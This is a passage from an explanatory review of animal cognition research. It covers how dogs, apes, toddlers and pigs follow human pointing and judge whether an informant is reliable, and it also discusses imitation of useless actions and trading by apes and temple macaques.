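The dogs and the setting also differed between the pilot and the main experiment. Nearly all the pilot dogs were purebred pets, compared with just over half in the main experiment. Most of the pilot dogs were with their owners, and the pilot dogs were rewarded with sausage. Several sites in the main experiment reported more anxious dogs than before the pandemic, some of which would not eat in the test room. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

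Comparing two versions of a pointing gesture can't reveal much about how dogs understand it if they hardly follow it. Espinosa and colleagues accept this, and add that the other explanations don't easily account for the low scores either, because dogs that felt obliged to obey, or that had learned to expect treats where people point, should have done much better than 53%.

The main defence of the dogs is that the gesture was unusually hard, because the experimenter knelt, pointed across the body with the far arm, and never looked at the cup. *Pointing on the Other Side* offers some support for this. In that experiment, 81% of dogs reliably followed a point made with the arm nearest the cup, but only 45% reliably followed a cross-body point. The pet dogs also saw cross-body points from a seated person, and overall they did no better than chance with the cross-body gesture.

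But other dogs have followed cross-body points that look harder than those in ManyDogs 1. In studies by Lakatos and colleagues and by Pongrácz and colleagues, the finger was 120 cm from the container, four times as far as in ManyDogs 1, and the point lasted one second instead of two. The dogs still scored about 70%. The outline of the arm may be one reason. Lakatos's team found that dogs struggled when no part of a cross-body arm stuck out past the person's body. In ManyDogs 1, each cup was 50 cm from the middle and the fingertip about 30 cm from the cup, so the hand may have been as little as 20 cm from the experimenter's midline and might hardly have stuck out past the body.

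The hard gesture probably explains some of the gap between ManyDogs 1 and earlier experiments, but not the gap between ManyDogs 1 and its own pilot, which used the same gesture. Some of the earlier scores are probably too high because journals publish positive results more readily. Espinosa and colleagues cite a comparison in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive findings, compared with 44% of papers whose methods reviewers had approved in advance.

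### Pointing, gazing and a fake throw

Völter and colleagues tried to find out what a dog looks at before it chooses. They fitted 20 pet dogs with goggles that carried two cameras, one aimed at the right eye and one at the scene ahead. The owners had spent weeks getting the dogs used to the goggles. The experimenter hid food in one of two bowls, looked at the dog and said its name, and then did one of five things:

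- pointed at the right bowl with the nearer arm while looking at it (72% correct)
- pointed at it while still facing forward (64%)
- looked back and forth between the dog and the bowl (57%)
- pretended to throw a ball towards it (50%)
- gave no cue (42%)

Dogs scored reliably above chance only with the two kinds of pointing. The fake throw drew their gaze to the correct side about as much as pointing did, but their gaze did not settle on the bowl. After a pointing gesture, the dogs often looked from the hand to the bowl. They chose the correct bowl 72% of the time when they had looked at it and 54% of the time when they had not.

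This is good evidence that dogs don't treat every sideways movement of an arm as a cue. Völter and colleagues also conclude that dogs are sensitive to what a pointing gesture refers to. That seems less certain, because the two gestures differed in more than meaning. The pointing hand stayed still for three seconds, 15 to 30 cm from the bowl, while the throwing hand went back behind the experimenter in the same movement. Dogs could also have learned to associate throwing with balls and pointing with food. The result therefore doesn't show whether dogs took the point as information or relied on a learned association, or how much of the effect came from the hand staying near the bowl.

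Dogs follow pointing more successfully when the person also looks at the cup, which may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. In ManyDogs 1 the experimenter did not look at the cup, while the dogs in Kaminski's study scored about 72% with a cross-body point when the person looked back and forth between the dog and the cup.

### Search habits and the pull of a hand

Dogs could also score low even if they understand pointing. They tend to wander with their noses down when searching for food, so a dog might set off toward the right cup and then turn aside to the wrong one. *Point-Following Among Dogs with Shared Orientation in a Radial Arm Maze* (2026) tested this idea by putting low walls between the cups for 24 dogs and leaving the floor open for another 13. Each dog's owner sat behind it and pointed, so that both faced the same way. Some trials used two cups and others used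 six.

When choosing between two cups, dogs with walls were correct 68% of the time and dogs without them 56%. With six cups, the scores were 31% and 21%. Neither difference was statistically reliable, and the preprint concludes that search habits do not explain the dogs' errors. The groups were too small to support that conclusion, and dogs with walls scored higher in both tasks. However, in the six-cup task, dogs also scored higher with walls than without them when nobody pointed (24% versus 16%), so any benefit of the walls may have been unrelated to understanding pointing. A second version of the experiment, with scented strips leading to the cups, ended after three dogs.

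The six cups are more informative than the walls. With two cups, the dogs scored about 63% overall, which under the model above would mean they followed 26% of points and guessed on the rest. If following a point meant knowing exactly which cup the owner meant, they should have found the food about 38% of the time with six cups. If a point only draws attention towards a cup and multiplies the odds of choosing it by a fixed amount, they should have found it about 25% of the time. The actual scores, 21% and 31%, are closer to 25%, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true rate for the dogs with walls might have been near 38%.

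In *Referential and attentional accounts of dog point-following in an asymmetric multi-cup design*, Mugleston, Huang and Dahl (2026) reached a similar result with a different arrangement. The eye-tracking experiment used two bowls, so a dog that chose a side also chose a bowl. To separate choosing the right side from choosing the right cup, they put six cups in unequal groups, such as two on one side and four on the other. Pointing helped dogs reach the correct side, but once there, they showed little extra ability to pick the correct cup. A model based only on attention accounted for most of the results, and adding some understanding of the target improved it slightly.

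### What the dog gains

Together, these experiments suggest that dogs follow pointing through a mixture of attention and learning. A hand draws the dog's eyes to one side, and the dog learns from experience which hands are worth following and how closely to watch them. Some dogs may also treat a point as information. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on eye contact and gaze, but the largest test of eye contact found no benefit.

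A dog can benefit from pointing without understanding it or knowing how the person knew where the food was. When the experimenter in Vienna both pointed and looked, the average dog found food on 72 of every 100 trials, 22 more than it would have by guessing. In ManyDogs 1, dogs found it on about three more trials per 100 than they would have by guessing. The gain depends on how clear the gesture is and how closely the dog watches. It also depends on the person pointing at the right cup, which the person always did in nearly all of these experiments.

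## How animals judge whether a person's cues are reliable

A dog that follows a pointing hand to a cup soon finds out whether there is food under it. In an outcome check like this, an animal judges a partner by a result it can observe, without understanding the partner's reasoning. To benefit from the check, the dog must also remember who sent it to an empty cup and follow that person less than others. Psychologists call this selective trust, and the person who gives the cue an informant.

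### What a record of cues is worth

A simple formula shows how much an animal could learn from an informant's record. Suppose the informant has given *s* good cues, which led to food, and *f* bad ones, which did not. If the animal started with no idea how reliable the informant was, its estimate of the chance that the next cue is good should be

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 are equivalent to counting one good cue and one bad cue before the first real one, so a single trial can't move the estimate to 0 or 1.

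Twelve good cues and no bad ones give an estimated reliability of 13/14, or 0.93, while six good and six bad give 7/14, or 0.5. With two hiding places, a guess is also right half the time, so an animal that follows all of the second informant's cues finds as much food as one that guesses.

After twelve bad cues and no good ones, the estimated probability that the next cue is right is 1/14, or 0.07. If there are only two cups, a wrong cue means the food is in the other one, so an animal that always chooses the cup the person didn't indicate can expect to be right with probability 0.93. A person who is always wrong is therefore as informative as one who is always right, as long as the animal can learn to reverse the cue. This isn't true with six cups, because ruling out one still leaves five.

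### One person who starts to mislead

In *Do dogs follow behavioral cues from an unreliable human?*, Takaoka, Maeda and colleagues (2014) tested whether pet dogs still follow a person's pointing after it has been misleading. In the first phase, an experimenter pointed at the container with food, which the dog could not see. In the second, the experimenter showed the dog what was in both containers and then pointed at the empty one. The third phase repeated the first. Most dogs followed the pointing in the first phase, but many fewer did so in the third. According to Schmid, Karg and colleagues (2017) in *Great apes are sensitive to prior reliability of an informant*, the dogs had seen the experimenter point at the empty container only twice by then.

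A second experiment tested whether the dogs had simply lost interest in the game. A new person did the pointing in the third phase, and the dogs followed it.

The formula gives an estimate of 0.5 both for a person who has pointed correctly twice and misleadingly twice and for a stranger with no record. Dogs that relied only on each person's own record would have treated the two people alike. The dogs seem instead to have given the stranger the trust they give people in general, and to have withdrawn it only from the person who misled them. Such selective trust is useful, although a new face might also have revived their attention.

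### Two people who disagree

Pelgrim, Espinosa and colleagues (2021), in *What's the Point?*, ran three experiments with pet dogs in Toronto. In the first, 35 dogs each had 12 trials in which they watched an informant put a treat under one of two cups and then point at a cup. The 16 dogs with an accurate informant found the treat in an average of 11.6 trials. The other 19, whose informant always pointed at the empty cup, averaged 7.9. That is better than chance, so these dogs did not treat pointing as an order they had to obey. But they still chose the empty cup about a third of the time, even though they had just watched the treat go under the other one. They also did not improve with practice. Fifteen of the 19 chose correctly on the first trial, and 10 did on the last.

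The second experiment tested whether dogs can use a person's past accuracy when they have no other information about where a treat is. Sixteen dogs had 12 trials each with an accurate informant and an inaccurate one, separately, and again saw where the treat went. On average, they followed the accurate informant on 9.9 trials and the inaccurate one on 5.7. Then both informants sat side by side, blocked the dog's view while one of them hid a treat, and pointed at different cups. The dogs chose the accurate informant's cup on an average of 6.7 of 12 trials, which is not reliably different from chance.

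Pelgrim and colleagues suspected that the screens and the second person had confused the dogs. In the third experiment, they first had 22 dogs practice finding treats that someone had put down behind a screen, over two visits. Both informants then sat together and pointed at clear dishes, so the dogs could see which informant was right. When opaque dishes replaced the clear ones, the dogs chose the accurate informant's dish on 6.95 of 12 trials, reliably above chance.

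Pelgrim and colleagues conclude that dogs can use a person's past accuracy but find it difficult. They also think practice helped the dogs do this, which seems doubtful because dogs scored 56% without it and 58% with it. The 58% result is statistically reliable mainly because more dogs took part and their scores varied less.

A score of 58% is also low given the evidence the dogs had. Twelve correct points from one person and 12 wrong ones from the other give estimated accuracies of 0.93 and 0.07, so a dog that made full use of the record would almost always choose the accurate informant. Dogs that used the record on about one trial in six and guessed on the rest would score about 58%. The dogs may also have learned something simpler, because in the third experiment the accurate informant always sat on the side with the treat. A dog could do well by going towards the person it had eaten beside,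 without judging anyone's pointing.

### Pointing at a container that is visibly empty

Dogs sometimes follow a person even when they can see that the person is wrong. Dwyer and Cole (2018), in *Domesticated dogs (Canis familiaris) tend to follow repeated deceptive human cues*, tested eight pet dogs with transparent containers. On 20 trials, one person stood behind the container with food and pointed at it, and on another 20, a different person did the same with the empty container. The dogs never completely stopped following the second person, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Loyal to a fault*. Dwyer (2013), in *Do Tamed Domesticated Dogs (Canis familiaris) Ignore Deceptive Human Cues*, had similarly found that dogs almost always went where an honest person indicated, and that they chose a deceptive person's empty bucket about as often as the bucket with visible food.

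Eight dogs is a very small sample, and other experiments have had better results. Pelgrim and colleagues cite one by Kundey and colleagues in which dogs learned within 12 trials to ignore a person who pointed away from visible food.

Petter and colleagues hid food in one of two containers and introduced dogs to one person who always pointed to the correct container and another who always pointed to the wrong one. The dogs tended to follow the first person and performed at chance with the second. They told the two people apart, which is usually taken as a success, but they learned only to discount the second person's pointing, not to reverse it. They could have found the food every time by choosing the container that person didn't point to.

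Dwyer and Cole suggest that dogs inherit a strong readiness to follow people because they were selected for attention to humans. The Psychonomic Society adds that obedience may benefit a pet dog, because people control most of what happens to it. This seems plausible if the owner is kind and might, for example, be calling the dog away from a road. But the same readiness also lets an unkind person lead a dog away from food it can see.

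### Informants who could not have known

An animal that judges a person's cues by their outcomes must be misled at least once before it learns that the cues are unreliable. A dog could avoid this by noticing whether the person was in a position to know where the food was. Researchers test for this ability with guesser–knower experiments, like Povinelli's with chimpanzees, in which one person (the knower) sees where the food goes and another (the guesser) does not.

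Dogs judge fairly well whether a person's cues are reliable. *Canine perspective-taking* (Huber and Lonardo, 2023) lists the results of several experiments in which dogs chose between a "knower", who knew where the food was, and a "guesser", who did not. In one by Cooper and colleagues, 15 dogs chose the knower on 64% of trials, and 93% did so on the first trial. In experiments by Maginnity and Grace, dogs chose the knower 73% of the time when the guesser had been out of the room, and 64% of the time when the guesser covered her eyes and the knower covered her cheeks. The dogs showed no real preference when both people knew equally well where the food was.

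Catala and colleagues had two informants behave identically. Both looked in the same way while a third person hid the food, but only one stood where the hiding place was in view. The dogs preferred this informant from the first trial, so they can't have learned the preference during the test. They may have learned earlier in life that people who face food know where it is.

A person can also have out-of-date information. *Popperian Dogs*, a review of reasoning in dogs, describes an experiment in which Lonardo and colleagues tested 260 dogs with two opaque buckets. Each dog saw food moved from one bucket to the other, and then an informant suggested the bucket that was now empty. Some informants had seen the move and knew they were misleading the dog, while others had missed it and believed the food was still in the first bucket.

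*Is dogs’ tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues*, a later experiment on what the informant could hear, found that 38.5% of the dogs went to the empty bucket overall. More dogs did so when the informant was mistaken, although terriers were an exception. *Investigating belief understanding in children* notes that researchers had expected the opposite pattern from the human literature, because anyone who realises that an informant missed the move should ignore the advice.

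An honest mistake misled more dogs than a deliberate deception, even though the dogs had seen where the food went. The dogs may have been warier of someone who knew that the bucket was empty and sent them there anyway, which would mean that they responded more to the person's intentions than to the person's knowledge. Alternatively, the informant's outdated belief may have interfered with the dogs' own memory of where the food was, an effect that researchers have also reported in chimpanzees and human infants.

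### Great apes and a familiar person

Schmid and colleagues studied whether apes that find a person unreliable in one task also pay less attention to that person in another. They tested 33 apes at Leipzig Zoo (16 chimpanzees, seven bonobos, four gorillas and six orang-utans). An experimenter hid food under one of two cups, then looked under a cup and made an excited sound. He looked under the cup with food in the reliable condition and the empty cup in the unreliable one. Afterwards he turned to look at one of two objects behind barriers, and the researchers recorded whether the ape looked the same way.

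Every ape was tested in both a reliable and an unreliable condition. The 18 apes that started with the reliable condition followed the experimenter's gaze much less once he became unreliable. The other 15 started with the unreliable condition and followed his gaze about equally often in both. Schmid and colleagues attribute this difference to boredom. Apes gradually stop following a gaze that leads to nothing interesting, and in the second group this decline may have cancelled out the effect of the experimenter becoming reliable.

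That could be right, but boredom matters least in each ape's first condition, and the two groups did not reliably differ there. The sample also left out three chimpanzees that were still following the misleading cue on more than six of eight trials in their eighth session, so the remaining apes were probably more selective than average.

The apes may have had little reason to change their minds about the experimenter, because they had known him for months and still got the food after a short delay when they chose the empty cup. If he had already given an ape 200 good cues of any kind, 16 bad ones would lower its estimate of his reliability only from 0.995 to 0.92. A person with a long good record can therefore mislead an animal a few times, by mistake or on purpose, without losing much of its trust.

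### Toddlers, dogs and pigs

An animal can learn to distrust a particular gesture without learning to distrust the person who makes it. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tried to separate the two by having unreliable people change their gestures. They tested 36 two-year-old children in Scotland, and 39 pet dogs and 21 Kune Kune pigs in Austria. The reward was a toy for the children, sausage or cheese for the dogs, and apple or bread for the pigs. The experiment had the following stages:

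1. Three people in differently coloured clothes show themselves. One of them, the demonstrator, introduces each new action and is always right. Of the other two, the reliable informant is always right and the unreliable informant is right half the time.
2. An informant crouches behind one of two screens, as if to leave a reward there, and the subject then searches behind one screen. There are six trials with each informant.
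3. The informants change to a new action. They kneel between the screens, reach behind both, and lift a container above one of them. There are again six trials each.
4. The informants change again. They stay between the screens while a sound, such as food rattling in a box, comes from behind one of them. There are four trials each.
5. Both informants appear together in four further tasks, in which the subject can choose between them. In one of these, they point at different bowls.

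The unreliable informant gave a misleading cue on the first trial with each action. By the time the sounds began, the reliable informant had given 12 good cues, and the unreliable one had given six good and six bad. The formula gives 0.93 and 0.5 for these records. A subject that tracked the two informants separately should have followed the reliable informant's first sound and treated the unreliable informant's as no better than chance.

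None of the three species distinguished the reliable informant from the unreliable one. They followed both equally often and hesitated equally long before choosing, even on the first trial with a new action. When the two informants appeared together, the subjects chose the reliable one 49.8% of the time. Of the 88 subjects that finished these tasks, four chose the reliable informant on more than 80% of trials, and another four chose the unreliable one on more than 80%.

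The subjects followed the informants less as the experiment went on. The decline was steepest in the children, and by the end neither the children nor the pigs followed the informants more often than chance. The dogs still followed them on more than 75% of the sound trials. Blakey and colleagues suggest that the subjects may have treated the two informants as a single source and grown wary of both, or just become unsure what to do.

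The decline may also have occurred because the later actions were harder to read. Blakey and colleagues doubt this, because the dogs kept following the sounds, and because the toddlers, who should have been best at reading the actions, lost the most trust. But every subject saw the actions in the same order, so tiredness and fainter cues could have produced much of the decline. It is therefore more certain that the subjects failed to tell the informants apart than that the bad cues made them wary.

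### The cost of unselective trust

Telling the informants apart matters because it protects an animal from bad advice while letting it keep using good advice. A child who stopped following anyone would have found the toy half the time, although one of the two informants could have led the child to it every time. A dog that followed everyone would have found food on all of the trials with the reliable informant and half of those with the other, or 75% overall.

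Following everyone was better than following no one. Even the pooled record of both informants, 18 good cues and six bad, gives an estimated 0.73 chance that a cue is correct, well above a guess. But if an informant were wrong most of the time, the dog would lose food by following everyone.

Unselective trust also removes a reason for people to be careful, because the animal cooperates as much with a careless person as with an accurate one.

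The experiment is weaker evidence about what these species can do. In the trials with one informant at a time, a subject that knew the informant was unreliable could still follow the cue because it had no better option. The tasks with both informants together are a fairer test, since following the reliable one led to more food. But the subjects had seen only eight misleading trials by then. Kovács (2023) notes in *Can dogs and pigs assess the reliability of human informants?*, a thesis on the dogs and pigs in this project, that these trials came among a much larger number of informative ones.

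The informants also never addressed the subjects, unlike a person who looks at a dog and points. Blakey and colleagues excluded 15 dogs, 14 pigs and seven children that had not followed the demonstrator on at least three of the first four trials, which may have removed the most cautious subjects.

The dogs in Takaoka's experiment became warier of a person after only two misleading pointing gestures. They had just seen what was in both containers, so the error was obvious, and the person used the same gesture throughout. Dogs may learn that a person's pointing is unreliable much more easily than they learn that the person is unreliable in general.

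### Adults in the same test

Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, gave a video version of the test to 120 adults, most of them young. For half of them, a wrong choice simply produced no reward. The other half saw a black X and then the reward appearing in the other place.

Both groups followed the unreliable informant less than the reliable one. The difference was much larger in the group given stronger feedback, where it appeared after two or three misleading trials. In that group, 20 of the 60 adults clearly distinguished between the informants and 28 kept following both. In the group given weaker feedback, only five distinguished between them and 47 followed both.

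Some of the adults who followed both informants had probably noticed the difference between them but seen no advantage in acting on it. When the two informants later appeared together, followers who had received strong feedback chose the reliable one on an average of 3.8 of six trials, significantly above chance, while those who had received weak feedback showed no preference.

These results make the failure of the toddlers, dogs and pigs less surprising. The feedback they got was somewhere between the two versions. After a wrong choice, the experimenters pulled the reward out from behind the other screen and tried to let the subject see it. If most adults show little sign of noticing an unreliable person when errors are merely disappointing, a dog that finds nothing behind a screen may not learn to distrust the person. Judging people by outcomes works much better when the animal can see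 what it should have done.

### Generous and selfish people

Dogs could also judge people by how freely they share food. *Do dogs form reputations of humans?* (Jim, Belfiore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 pet dogs in Vienna. Each dog approached two unfamiliar women, six times per woman. One always fed the dog a piece of sausage, and the other told it that it couldn't have any and turned away. The two women then stood in the enclosure together, both showing sausage. On each of 12 trials the dog could go to either woman, but only the generous one fed it.

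The dogs chose between the women at random and did not improve over the 12 trials. Two dogs reliably preferred the generous woman and one preferred the selfish woman, although luck alone would produce one or two such results among 40 dogs. By choosing at random, the dogs missed about half the sausage on offer.

Jim and colleagues also tested whether dogs learn from watching others. Twenty of the dogs saw the women feed or refuse another dog, and the other 20 saw the same gestures with no dog there. Neither group preferred the generous woman afterwards.

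Jim and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which dogs preferred generous, competent or cooperative people after dealing with them directly, and about as many in which the dogs did not. The early evidence that dogs learn by watching is weaker, because the people often stayed in the same places, so a dog could have been choosing a place rather than a person.

Some features of the Vienna test may have hidden a real ability. None of the dogs had gone without food beforehand, and 15 of them kept choosing the same side, perhaps because one side had more shade. Leaving out those 15 did not change the result. The dogs may also have needed more experience. In a similar experiment, four of seven chimpanzees came to choose the generous person reliably, but only after between 32 and 184 trials.

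Pet dogs may also have little need for this skill. Most of the people they meet are friendly, and even someone who has refused a dog often gives it something if it keeps asking. Jim and colleagues suggest testing street dogs, which can miss a meal by choosing the wrong person.

### Russell's chicken

All these checks have a limit that better memory or clearer feedback would not remove. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose keeper feeds it every day and eventually wrings its neck. The formula's estimate that the keeper will feed the chicken again rises with every meal, so it is highest on the day the chicken dies. After 98 good days, the estimate is 99/100, or 0.99.

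One problem is that the formula counts good and bad days without weighing how good or bad they are. If the probability of a good day is 0.99, approaching the keeper is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad day is less than 99 times the benefit of a good one, and for a chicken, death is a far greater loss than 99 meals.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the informant has a fixed chance of being right each time. That assumption suits a person who is careless or badly informed, but not a partner who chooses when to betray the animal, because such a partner can be perfectly reliable until then. The keeper in Russell's example has a good reason to feed the chicken well until killing it, since a fatter chicken makes a better meal.

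Suppose the chicken started out thinking its keeper was equally likely to be raising it as a pet or for meat. Either kind of keeper would have fed it on all 98 days, so the feeding is no evidence for one over the other. The odds should still be even on day 99, and they would stay even after another hundred days of feeding.

Unlike this keeper, the informants in these experiments were always right, always wrong, right half the time, or misleading at a point the experimenter had fixed in advance.

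The chicken's best warning would have been how the keeper treated earlier chickens, but to use it, the chicken would have had to see that treatment and infer its own future from it. The dogs in Vienna watched a woman refuse food to another dog six times, and then approached her as readily as they approached the woman who had shared.

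## What apes and monkeys learn from human cues, tools and trades

Chimpanzees are among humans' closest relatives, yet in early tests they made less use of human pointing than dogs did. Tomasello (2006) describes a test in which a person acting as a helper pointed to the bucket that held food. The apes were attentive and motivated on almost every trial but chose at random, while two-year-old children did very well.

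Apes readily look where a person is looking or pointing, and may fetch food they see there. They have trouble when the food is hidden, because they also have to work out why someone would draw their attention to a dull container, as *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing* explains.

### Helpful and hostile people

Chimpanzees were better at finding food when the person wanted it for himself. Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, compared a helper who pointed at the right container with a rival who reached for it but couldn't get to it. The chimpanzees found the food when the rival reached but not when the helper pointed, although the two gestures looked much alike.

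One explanation is that chimpanzees don't expect help with food, since primates rarely tell each other where to find food that one animal could keep for itself. A chimpanzee can make sense of a rival's reach without any idea of helping, because the rival wants what is in the bucket. A chimpanzee that follows the reach relies only on the rival's competence, not on his goodwill.

Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, tested whether apes could also learn from what a hostile person communicated to them. Ten chimpanzees and two bonobos at Leipzig Zoo each met two experimenters. One, who had earlier let the ape take pieces of banana, pointed at the container with food and said "Look here". The other, who had kept pulling the banana away, held out a palm towards the container with food and firmly told the ape not to take that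 one. The apes found the food on 56% of trials with the friendly person, which was no better than chance, and on 69% with the hostile one.

Herrmann and Tomasello think the apes inferred that nobody would forbid an empty container. But a stern voice may simply have held their attention better. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes a similar objection to the experiment with the reaching rival. In that experiment, chimpanzees had to open a transparent panel before they chose, and they lost more by choosing wrongly, so they had more reason to watch closely.

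MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, got the opposite result when the food was in plain view. They put a piece of banana on each side of a table and pointed at one piece from about 5 cm away. Twenty apes were allowed to eat only the piece the person pointed at, and they chose it 69% of the time. Another 20 were allowed to eat only the other piece, and they chose it 42% of the time.

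These results conflict less than they seem to if we count how often the apes went where the arm pointed, whatever the person meant by it:

| Experiment | Helpful gesture | Forbidding gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and Tomasello, hidden food | 56% | 69% |
| MacLean and Hare, visible food | 69% | 58% |

A general tendency to go towards an outstretched arm would explain most of the results in this table. The apes' success with the hostile person is therefore weak evidence that they understood the person's motive. This tendency would not explain why the friendly point at hidden food had so little effect.

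### Distance, cages and upbringing

Apes and dogs have usually taken different versions of the object-choice task. Most dogs cross an open room to reach cups set well apart. Apes usually sit behind mesh or a window with the containers close together on a small table, where they can reach for one without paying much attention to the person. In 2012, Mulcahy and Hedge reviewed the methods of 63 object-choice studies and found that apes followed pointing gestures more often when the layout resembled the one used for dogs.

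Pointing can be harder for chimpanzees to follow when the finger is further from the container. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* describes how researchers trained seven chimpanzees to follow a finger held close to the right box. When the researchers moved the finger further away, five of the seven fell from perfect scores to chance. When the person stood nearer the wrong box while pointing at the right one, all seven chose the wrong box. They seem to have learned to go to whichever box was nearest the person's hand or body. Three-year-old children got the same problems right from the first trial.

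Upbringing also differs, because most pet dogs live in human homes and most of the apes did not. In 2010 Heidi Lyn and colleagues found that chimpanzees and bonobos raised in a language-rich human environment used people's cues better than those from ordinary laboratory housing. In *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?* (2013), Hopkins, Russell and colleagues found that some chimpanzees matched the scores reported for pet dogs, and argued that small differences in method can have a large effect.

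But when Hopkins's group later tested 138 chimpanzees, they found no effect of rearing. About 43% of the chimpanzees passed individually. However, the finger was right beside the target and many of the chimpanzees had taken part in earlier experiments, so the task may have been easy enough to hide any benefit of a human upbringing.

Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, suspected that chimpanzees looking for food just don't pay attention to people. They tested nine chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, none of them raised like a human child. One of two boxes, 1.5 metres apart, held tools that the chimpanzee needed to get some grapes, and it had a key that could open only one box per trial. The experimenter squatted midway between the boxes and gave one of three sets of cues:

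- a lasting cross-body point and a gaze at the right box, along with the chimpanzee's name and imitations of the grunts that chimpanzees make around food (73% correct)
- the same point and gaze in silence (53%)
- the gaze and the grunts, without the name or the point (46%)

Only the first score was reliably above chance. Melis and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees understand helpful pointing once they are paying attention. They have good evidence that attention matters, but weaker evidence that the chimpanzees understood the point as help, because a sound that makes a chimpanzee look up would also help one that had only learned that hands lead to food. It's also unclear which sound mattered. The friendly experimenter in Leipzig had also called each ape's name, with little success, so the food grunts may have been important.

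The chimpanzees did about as well with the sounds as the pet dogs did in the eye-tracking experiment, and about as well without them as the dogs did in ManyDogs 1. The tasks differ too much to rank the species, but the old claim that dogs can use pointing and chimpanzees can't no longer looks right. Chimpanzees seem to need more persuading than dogs to watch a person at all. As a result, they miss out on food when the person is helpful, but they are also harder to mislead.

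### Copying useless actions

People can also show an animal how to do something it hasn't worked out for itself, such as getting food out of a box with a stick. The animal then has to decide which of the person's actions to copy. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten tested young wild-born chimpanzees at an African sanctuary, and children aged three and four, with a puzzle box:

1. The box has a hole in the top and an opening in the front. The food is behind the front opening, and a barrier inside the box separates it from the hole in the top.
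2. A person uses a stick to uncover the hole in the top and pokes the stick into it. The stick hits the barrier, so the poking achieves nothing.
3. The person uncovers the front opening, puts the stick in and gets the food out.
4. The chimpanzee or child gets the stick and a turn with the box.
5. Each of them sees the demonstration with an opaque box and with a clear one. Only the clear box reveals that the poking does nothing.

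With the opaque box, the chimpanzees copied the useless poking along with the useful actions. With the clear box, they mostly left out the poking and went for the food. The children kept poking in both cases.

The chimpanzees relied on the person's method unless they could see for themselves how the box worked. This may not be true of all apes or all useless actions. In 2018 Zanna Clay and Claudio Tennie showed bonobos and children a person making pointless hand movements over a box before opening it. Many of the children copied the movements, but none of the bonobos did. But the movements never touched the box, so they may have looked useless in a way that poking a stick into a hole does not.

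Experiments on whether dogs copy useless actions have had mixed results. In 2017 Angie Johnston and colleagues showed dogs and dingoes how to open a puzzle box and included a useless action in the demonstration. Both dogs and dingoes used that action less as they gained experience with the box. But when Ludwig Huber and colleagues had owners touch coloured dots on a wall, which had nothing to do with opening a door to food, about half the dogs copied them. Fewer dogs did so in a later experiment where a stranger gave the demonstration. Dogs may copy their owners partly because of their relationship, not because they think touching the dots helps them get the food.

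Children also defer more than dogs do to people who point. Johnston, Huang and Santos (2018), in *Dogs do not demonstrate a human-like bias to defer to communicative cues*, built on an experiment in which one person had seen where a sticker went and another had not. When the two people put markers on different cups, four-year-olds followed the person who knew. When the two pointed instead, the children chose at random, as if they no longer considered who had seen the sticker. In the version for dogs, the dogs were better at rejecting the ignorant person's advice when she pointed than when she used a wooden marker.

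Copying everything protects a learner from leaving out a step whose purpose it can't see. Boiling drinking water looks like a waste of fuel to anyone who doesn't know about germs, and someone who skips it may fall ill. But the learner also copies mistakes, and a dishonest teacher can get it to do things that only benefit the teacher. Johnston and colleagues suggest that deferring usually benefits children because most of the people who teach them mean well.

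Dropping useless steps saves effort and protects against bad teachers, but only when the learner can tell which steps are useless. The clear box made that easy. A chimpanzee that also relied on sight when the danger was invisible would drop necessary steps, such as boiling water to kill germs.

### Trading with people

Apes and monkeys can also learn to trade. In a typical experiment, a person gives the animal a token such as a pebble or a piece of pipe, holds out a hand, and gives the animal food when it returns the token. This requires little trust, since the animal can't eat the token and loses nothing of value if the person doesn't give it food.

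In 2008 Sarah Brosnan and colleagues had chimpanzees trade food for food. The chimpanzees gave up food they liked less for food they liked more, but often kept what they had when the gain would have been small. Keeping it makes sense if the person might not hand over the better food. Suppose a chimpanzee holds food worth 1 to it and expects to receive the better food with probability *p*. The trade is worthwhile only if the better food is worth more than 1/*p*. If *p* is 0.8, a food worth 2 justifies the trade but one worth 1.2 does not. The chimpanzees may not have been considering the person's reliability, though, and may simply have found it hard to let go of food.

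Animals sometimes refuse trades they had accepted before. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, bonobos more often refused to exchange tokens when a partner received better food than they did. Researchers disagree about why. The animal may object to getting less than its partner, or it may be disappointed in the person, who could have given it the better food and chose not to. Jan Engelmann and colleagues found support for the disappointment explanation in 2017, when chimpanzees refused the poorer food more often if a person handed it out than if a machine did. The bonobo study reports that disappointment can't explain its results. Whatever the cause, a bonobo that refuses to trade gets no food, and the experimenter loses very little.

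Long-tailed macaques at the Uluwatu Temple in Bali have a stronger bargaining position. They steal hats, glasses, phones and other things from visitors and return them when someone, often temple staff, offers food. Nobody deliberately trained them to do this. Fany Brotcorne and colleagues reported in 2017 that the habit was more common in groups that spent more time around tourists.

In a 2021 study, Jean-Baptiste Leca and colleagues examined how well the macaques match their demands to the value of what they steal. They sorted the stolen objects by how much people wanted them back, and recorded which offers of food the monkeys accepted and rejected. Older monkeys tended to take the more valuable objects. When they held one, they were more likely to turn down offers until they got more food or a kind they preferred. Young monkeys were less successful at both stealing and bartering, which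 suggests that the skill comes with experience.

A macaque can learn to hold out for more food in exchange for a phone without knowing what a phone is for. People give up on a hair clip but keep raising their offers for a phone, so a monkey that refuses the first piece of fruit will learn that waiting brings better food for the phone but not for the hair clip. The results of waiting show the monkey how eager people are to get each object back. This also makes the evidence for economic reasoning less certain, because some of the match between an object's value and the food given for it comes from what people choose to offer. The monkeys could be good at bargaining just by remembering which objects had brought better food.

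### When the ape knows more

Sometimes the ape knows something the person doesn't. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested whether three male bonobos would share what they knew when doing so would get them food. One of them was Kanzi, who was famous for communicating with people through symbols on a keyboard.

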